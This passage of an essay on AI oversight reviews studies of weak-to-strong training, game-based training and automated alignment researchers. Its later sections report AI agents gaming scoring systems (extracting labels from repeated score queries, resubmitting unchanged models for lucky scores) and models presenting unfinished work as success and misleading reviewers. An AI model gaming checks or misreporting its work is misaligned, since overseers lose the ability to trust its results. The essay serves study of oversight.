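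In early September 2026, just before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao (2026) worried that an AI solution might settle the problem in a way that spoiled it as a source of further advances. He argued that the answer itself would change little in practice, because engineers and weather forecasters already know what their simulations can and can't do. In his view, most of the problem's value lay in what people would learn by solving it.

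It isn't yet clear how much people can learn from the Riemann proof. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compares it to Deep Blue's brute-force search and reports that, as far as mathematicians can tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. Zador is not a mathematician, and the comparison is based on an automatic analysis of the text and code. If the comparison is right, parts of the proof may be more like the 262-move chess win than like the rule for Counting-to-21. But the reduction from 17 million lines to 76,000 shows that much of the original length was avoidable, and later versions may have a plan that people can understand.

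How much these losses matter to an overseer depends on her task. A certificate is enough if she only has to decide whether a theorem is true. To decide which problem an AI system should work on next, or whether its method will work on a different problem, she needs to know something about why the method worked.

### Where a checker stops

In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. Neither game has been solved in the strict sense. A proof checker differs from a tablebase because it checks one argument at a time and has no list of answers. But somebody has to specify the question before either can help.

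For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already read the formal statement and agreed that it was the right one. The first of the four checks, which concerned meaning, relied on their judgment. The statement is short and was in Mathlib before the proof appeared, so nobody had to accept Claude's account of what it had proved, or worry that someone had changed a definition to make the theorem trivial.

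Most studies have no agreed statement of this kind. Suppose an AI system designs a test of whether a language model is honest. It asks the model 1,000 questions, finds 20 false answers, and concludes with 95 percent confidence that the model gives false answers to fewer than 3 percent of such questions. A program could check the derivation of that figure down to the axioms, but the check wouldn't show whether the false answers were lies or mistakes, whether the model lies about other things, or whether it answers differently when it suspects a test.

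Even if the researchers proved that the model satisfies a formal definition of honesty, people would still disagree about whether the definition captures what they mean by honesty. If the AI system wrote the definition, it might choose one that is easy to satisfy. The people who checked the Riemann proof could rule out such a substitution by comparing the theorem with the accepted statement of the hypothesis, but there is no accepted definition of honesty to compare with.

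A checker can still save the overseer time. In the honesty study, she could leave the calculation to a program and focus on whether the questions are good. A solved game gives her little practice at judging questions, because the rules of chess already define what counts as winning.

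## What happened when results from gradeable tasks were carried elsewhere

Researchers have applied several results from tasks with an answer key to other tasks, so we can check the arguments about solved games against what happened. None of these studies used a tablebase. The closest one used chess puzzles, and three others trained language models on small games.

### One training method on three kinds of task

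In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) used a weak language model in place of a human overseer and a strong one in place of a superhuman system. They trained the weak model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained the strong model on those labels, mistakes included. The strong model could copy the mistakes or use what it already knew to outperform its supervisor. PGR, the score Leike later recommended, measures which happened.

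The 2023 experiments used models related to GPT-4 on three kinds of task. The first was 22 sets of language questions, each question with two possible answers, on subjects such as ethics and common sense. The second was chess puzzles from Lichess. The third was reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, so that developers can use its predictions to train the chatbot.

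Each puzzle's solution is a sequence of best moves, and the model had to name the first one. The solution doesn't include values for other moves, so a move that loses the game and a move that wins more slowly would both count as wrong. A grader with a tablebase could distinguish them.

| Task | PGR with plain training | As the strong model gets larger | Change that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often over 0.5 for the largest models | Rises | Rewarding the strong model for trusting its own confident answers |
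| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 0.4 when the two models are close in size | Falls | Supervising in several small steps |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never over 0.2 | Stays low | Extra training on conversations without the ratings |

Someone who had seen only the chess results would have correctly predicted that the strong model would nearly always do better than its supervisor, but would have been wrong about the effect of model size. Larger models recovered less of the gap on chess puzzles but more of it on language questions.

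They would also have chosen the wrong remedy. For chess, the researchers placed two models of intermediate size between the weakest and the strongest, and each model supervised the next, much like the stepwise oversight that Engels and colleagues modelled. This raised PGR, especially for the largest models. In preliminary tests, the same method helped only slightly on language questions and not at all on reward modelling. Rewarding the strong model for its confident answers, even when they contradicted the labels, did work on language questions. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest model, it raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

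Burns and colleagues suspect that small steps help only on tasks where PGR falls as the gap between the two models widens. If they are right, a developer could check whether PGR falls this way before deciding whether to use small steps. But measuring PGR requires true labels, so the developer can't run this check on tasks that nobody can grade.

Reward modelling is the most like open-ended work of the three tasks, and it had the worst results, as sceptics would expect. But one study can't show that the lack of a clear criterion caused them. The researchers suggest that the models may have had no ready way to represent the comparison, which would explain why extra training on conversations raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2.

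They also give two reasons why all their results may be too optimistic. Future models may imitate human mistakes more easily than these models imitated the mistakes of smaller ones. The strong models may also have seen many of the answers in their training text. To test the second possibility, the researchers had an old image classifier supervise a newer model trained on unlabeled images. The PGR was still between about 0.4 and 0.6, so exposure to the answers can't fully explain the results.

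The chess results correctly predicted the direction of the effect on the other tasks, but not its size, its trend or the remedy. Consistency checks have a similarly mixed record, since their relationship with accuracy reversed between two sets of forecasting questions.

### Language models trained on games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by having them play noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker and a simple negotiation game against copies of themselves, with only the results as feedback. Although the training contained no mathematics problems, the average score of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, rose from 34.0 to 44.5 percent on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

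To find out what had carried over, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1, label the types of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72 percent of the games and 71 percent of the solutions. Expected-value calculation, which is essential in poker but has no use in many mathematics problems, appeared in 78 percent of the games and only 28 percent of the solutions.

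Models with more prior training gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a DeepSeek model that had already learned to reason gained 1.4. Perhaps the games mostly drew out abilities the less trained models already had, in which case other exercises might have worked just as well.

In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison needed to check this. They had an AI model write 26 new games, added the three from the earlier study, and had a larger model play them while writing out its reasoning. They then trained smaller models on these transcripts. For comparison, they trained other copies of the smaller models on the same amount of text from the larger model's solutions to logic, tracking and mathematics problems. The table shows average scores on 13 tests.

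| Model | Before training | After non-game problems | After the three original games | After all the games | After all the games, with the reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.8% | 60.6% | 62.5% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 67.2% | 68.4% | 70.3% | 13.3% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 53.7% | 42.7% | 47.9% | 8.4% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 61.8% | 62.7% | 65.1% | 17.7% |

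Qwen3-4B-Base gained 17.0 points from training on the games and 15.3 from training on ordinary problems instead, so most of the improvement required good examples of reasoning rather than games. On Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, ordinary problems did better than games by 5.8 points. However, the games didn't need answers supplied by people, as the ordinary problems did.

In the last column, the models were trained on only the chosen moves from the same games. All four ended up far below where they had started, probably in part because they had learned to answer without reasoning first. A tablebase could supply almost unlimited perfect moves, but it wouldn't explain them either.

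A further round of self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. Training on a wider variety of games also helped. With the number of transcripts held constant, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 59.1 percent with four families of games and 63.5 percent with 23. Miller and colleagues wanted to see findings recur across many kinds of games before trusting them elsewhere, and this result is a reason to use many games in training too.

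Neither study tested programming. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, did, and found that game training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on a set of short programming problems by about 10 points, to 77.9 percent. But their training did not rely on game results alone. GPT-4 also scored the reasoning, and the reward for a game was

adjusted reward = (result compared with the average) × (how general the reasoning is) + 0.2 × (how well it develops)

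A win that relied on a rule such as "King beats Queen" counted for less than one that relied on listing the cases and comparing their expected values. Some of what carried over to other tasks may have come from GPT-4's standard for good general reasoning.

Feng and colleagues also reran the earlier method with its official code. On one set of competition problems, where Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4 to 61.6 percent, the model trained in the rerun scored 45 percent, below the untrained model's 50. Such disagreements are likely when tests are small. On another competition in the same paper, an improvement from 3.3 to 13.3 percent means solving four problems out of 30 instead of one.

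These experiments give fairly good evidence that ability can transfer from games to mathematics, and some evidence that it can transfer to code. They don't show that a difficulty scale transfers, which would require problems with the same difficulty number to have the same error rate in both settings. Noughts and crosses lasts at most nine moves and many children can play it perfectly, yet practice at it was part of what helped models with competition mathematics. A game can therefore teach something useful without containing any problem as hard as the target task, and the improvement can't be used to predict how often the model will fail on a particular mathematics problem.

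Researchers could test the scale with the games that Li and colleagues generated, because many come in several sizes. They could measure how a model's error rate rises with board size, then check whether the same curve predicts its errors on increasingly difficult mathematics problems.

### From easy problems to hard ones

Two studies from 2024 kept the subject the same and changed only the difficulty. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues trained language models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. The questions ranged from primary-school science to university-level subjects. They measured difficulty in seven ways, six based on people, such as school grade, and one based on how badly a model did. Models trained on easy questions often did as well on the hard questions as models trained on hard ones.

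Sun, Yu and colleagues, in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, studied the overseer. They trained a model to judge solutions to competition mathematics problems from the lower of five difficulty levels, then used its judgements to select or reward solutions to harder problems. This improved performance on the harder problems, although nobody had marked solutions to them for training.

Both results give some reason to hope that an overseer can learn on problems it can judge and then handle harder ones. But the harder problems were hard only for a student or for a model of the time. People had written every test question for an exam or a competition, so each had a known answer. Neither study tested problems beyond human ability or tasks without clear right and wrong answers.

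Later work from Anthropic adds a reason for caution about tests of this kind. When researchers set AI agents to work on weak-to-strong training, they learned that a method can succeed on harder problems because the easy and hard sets share an accidental pattern, which a system can exploit without judging the problems at all.

### Automated researchers and their shortcuts

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem that Burns and colleagues had studied. The task was to train a 4-billion-parameter model on labels from a half-billion-parameter model, using examples where people had said which of two chatbot answers was better. Each agent proposed training methods, ran experiments and shared its findings with the others.

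Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which is almost as good as training on true labels. They worked a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

The researchers then tested two of the agents' methods on new sets of mathematics and programming answers, which the model had to judge as right or wrong. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The method with the highest PGR worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much worse on code.

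A test in Anthropic's production training was less successful. The researchers applied another of the better methods, which had scored 0.78, to Claude Sonnet 4 with a different set of chat preferences. The best version gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The way this method works helps explain the failure. It asks the strong model which of two answers is better, estimates how reliable the weak model's label is, and combines the two by Bayes' rule. Suppose, with invented figures, the weak model prefers answer A and is right 70 percent of the time. If the strong model gives B a 90 percent chance of being better, the odds in favour of B are

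(0.3 / 0.7) × (0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 3.9

or about 79 percent, so the method changes the label to B. If the strong model gives B only a 52 percent chance, the result is about 32 percent, and the label stays as it was.

In production, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited these preferences poorly, since they tried only a forced choice between A and B and never let the model reason first. They may be right, but they also conclude that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work with. A method that needs confident preferences will work elsewhere only if the new model has them too. Similarly, the copying trick in Chomp wins only when the two arms are equal.

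Some of the agents' other discoveries weren't methods of supervision at all.

- **Mathematics.** The most common answer to a problem was often correct, so an agent could mark answers without checking them.
- **Programming.** An agent grouped the solutions by which AI model had probably written them, then worked out which groups contained more correct ones. Agents also ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made both the supervisor and the strong model unnecessary.
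- **Random variation.** An agent trained the same model many times with different random starting points, kept the luckiest result and built on it.
- **The scoring service.** Agents could submit predictions and receive a PGR as often as they liked. By changing one prediction and watching whether the score rose, they could read off the true label.

None of the researchers had foreseen these shortcuts, although they had tried to make the tests hard to cheat. The programming test included a set of harder problems designed to catch shortcuts, but methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on those too. This would make sense if, for example, a model that writes better programs does so at every level of difficulty. Success on harder problems is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on problems from a different source.

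A solved game would remove some of these shortcuts but not all. If its positions were drawn at random from a tablebase, an agent couldn't infer the answers from an author's style. But an agent that received a score after every attempt could still extract the answers one at a time. The researchers found that limiting attempts helped only when the limit was very strict.

### Fixes that worked on withheld tests

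Anthropic's next study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), had better results. In it, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, their goal was to improve scores on three to five public benchmarks without damaging the model's general abilities. They closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score.

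For all ten problems, the agents' highest-ranked method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements held when the researchers applied selected methods to other models that were 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The methods also reduced misbehaviour in nearly all of a set of simulated conversations that nobody had used to select them.

The agents could not see the test questions, and another AI system checked their code for forbidden data before each run. The researchers still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts.

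The results seem to have transferred better partly because the agents had to improve on several benchmarks at once. Their score was the geometric mean of the improvements, which is zero if any of them is zero. An agent that closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would average 53 percent but score zero. A trick that works on only one benchmark therefore does little for the score. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for just one benchmark, the results did not generalise.

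An oversight method that improves verdicts only on chess endings may be exploiting something specific to them. A method that helps with all of chess, Chomp and Go is more likely to work on a fourth task. Advocates of staged tests could therefore start with several games in parallel.

The August study's test was also less demanding than the April study's production test. Its new benchmark still measured deception, and a method had only to do better than no treatment. In April, the researchers changed the data, the model and the training system together. The larger models in the August study were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

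The agents did have some success with a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is stronger than Sonnet 5, and closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score on the simulated conversations, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8. This is encouraging for people who hope that weaker systems can help align stronger ones. But Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions on that same model and received a score for each, so the result did not depend on carrying over a method from a smaller model.

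All these scores came from benchmarks or automated audits. Chen and colleagues chose the ten problems partly because people could already measure them, and they warn that their results may not generalise to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Anthropic adds in its summary of the work that some failures may be so rare or new that no benchmark for them exists, which would leave the agents with nothing to optimise.

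### When nobody can grade the work clearly

The evidence on open-ended tasks is mostly personal experience. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote in April 2026 that AI models often presented unfinished or careless work as a success. He saw this mainly on large tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check. For example, a model would skip the harder parts of an assignment and then produce a long list of what it had done. If he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually answered that it hadn't.

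Asking a second copy of the model to review the work helped in straightforward cases. In others, a persuasive write-up misled the reviewer, sometimes even when Greenblatt had told it to look for the kind of cheating that had occurred. He found that a reviewer's score could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, partly because runs in which the model cheated looked better even though it achieved less in them.

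If bad work looks better than good work, an overseer who accepts the most impressive proposals will choose bad ones more often than you would expect from her average error rate. This is a problem for any error rate measured in a game where the adviser makes honest mistakes. The same thing would happen with an adviser who chose where to lie, but Greenblatt doubts that the models intended sabotage and mainly blames their training.

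His account is based mostly on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on tasks near the limit of their abilities, and newer models have since replaced both. He gave a 70 percent chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year for the kind of work he was doing, but thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is almost as hard as doing the work. Leike's report of little progress on hard tasks with unclear criteria is consistent with this.

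METR has since tried to measure some of this work. It usually rates each task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

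METR's update included new tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

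METR's scale, which measures how long a person needs to complete a task, comes closer than anything else in this record to a difficulty scale that applies across different kinds of work. It can be applied to both writing a program and designing research, unlike the number of moves to checkmate. But people have to complete a task before anyone can time them, and some of METR's newest tasks are so long that it has to estimate the times. Tasks that take equally long also may not have equal error rates. Fixing a program for a day and designing a test of honesty for a day may give an overseer quite different opportunities to go wrong.

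None of these studies measured how an overseer's errors rise with difficulty in a solved game and then used the result to predict the same person's errors on other tasks. Most tested how well a system solved problems or learned from labels, not how well an overseer accepted good advice and rejected bad advice. Researchers could start by asking the same people to judge AI advice on chess endings and AI changes to programs, matched by how long each problem takes a person to solve. If error rates differed even between those two tasks, where people can check the answers, there would be little reason to expect similar rates on research plans.
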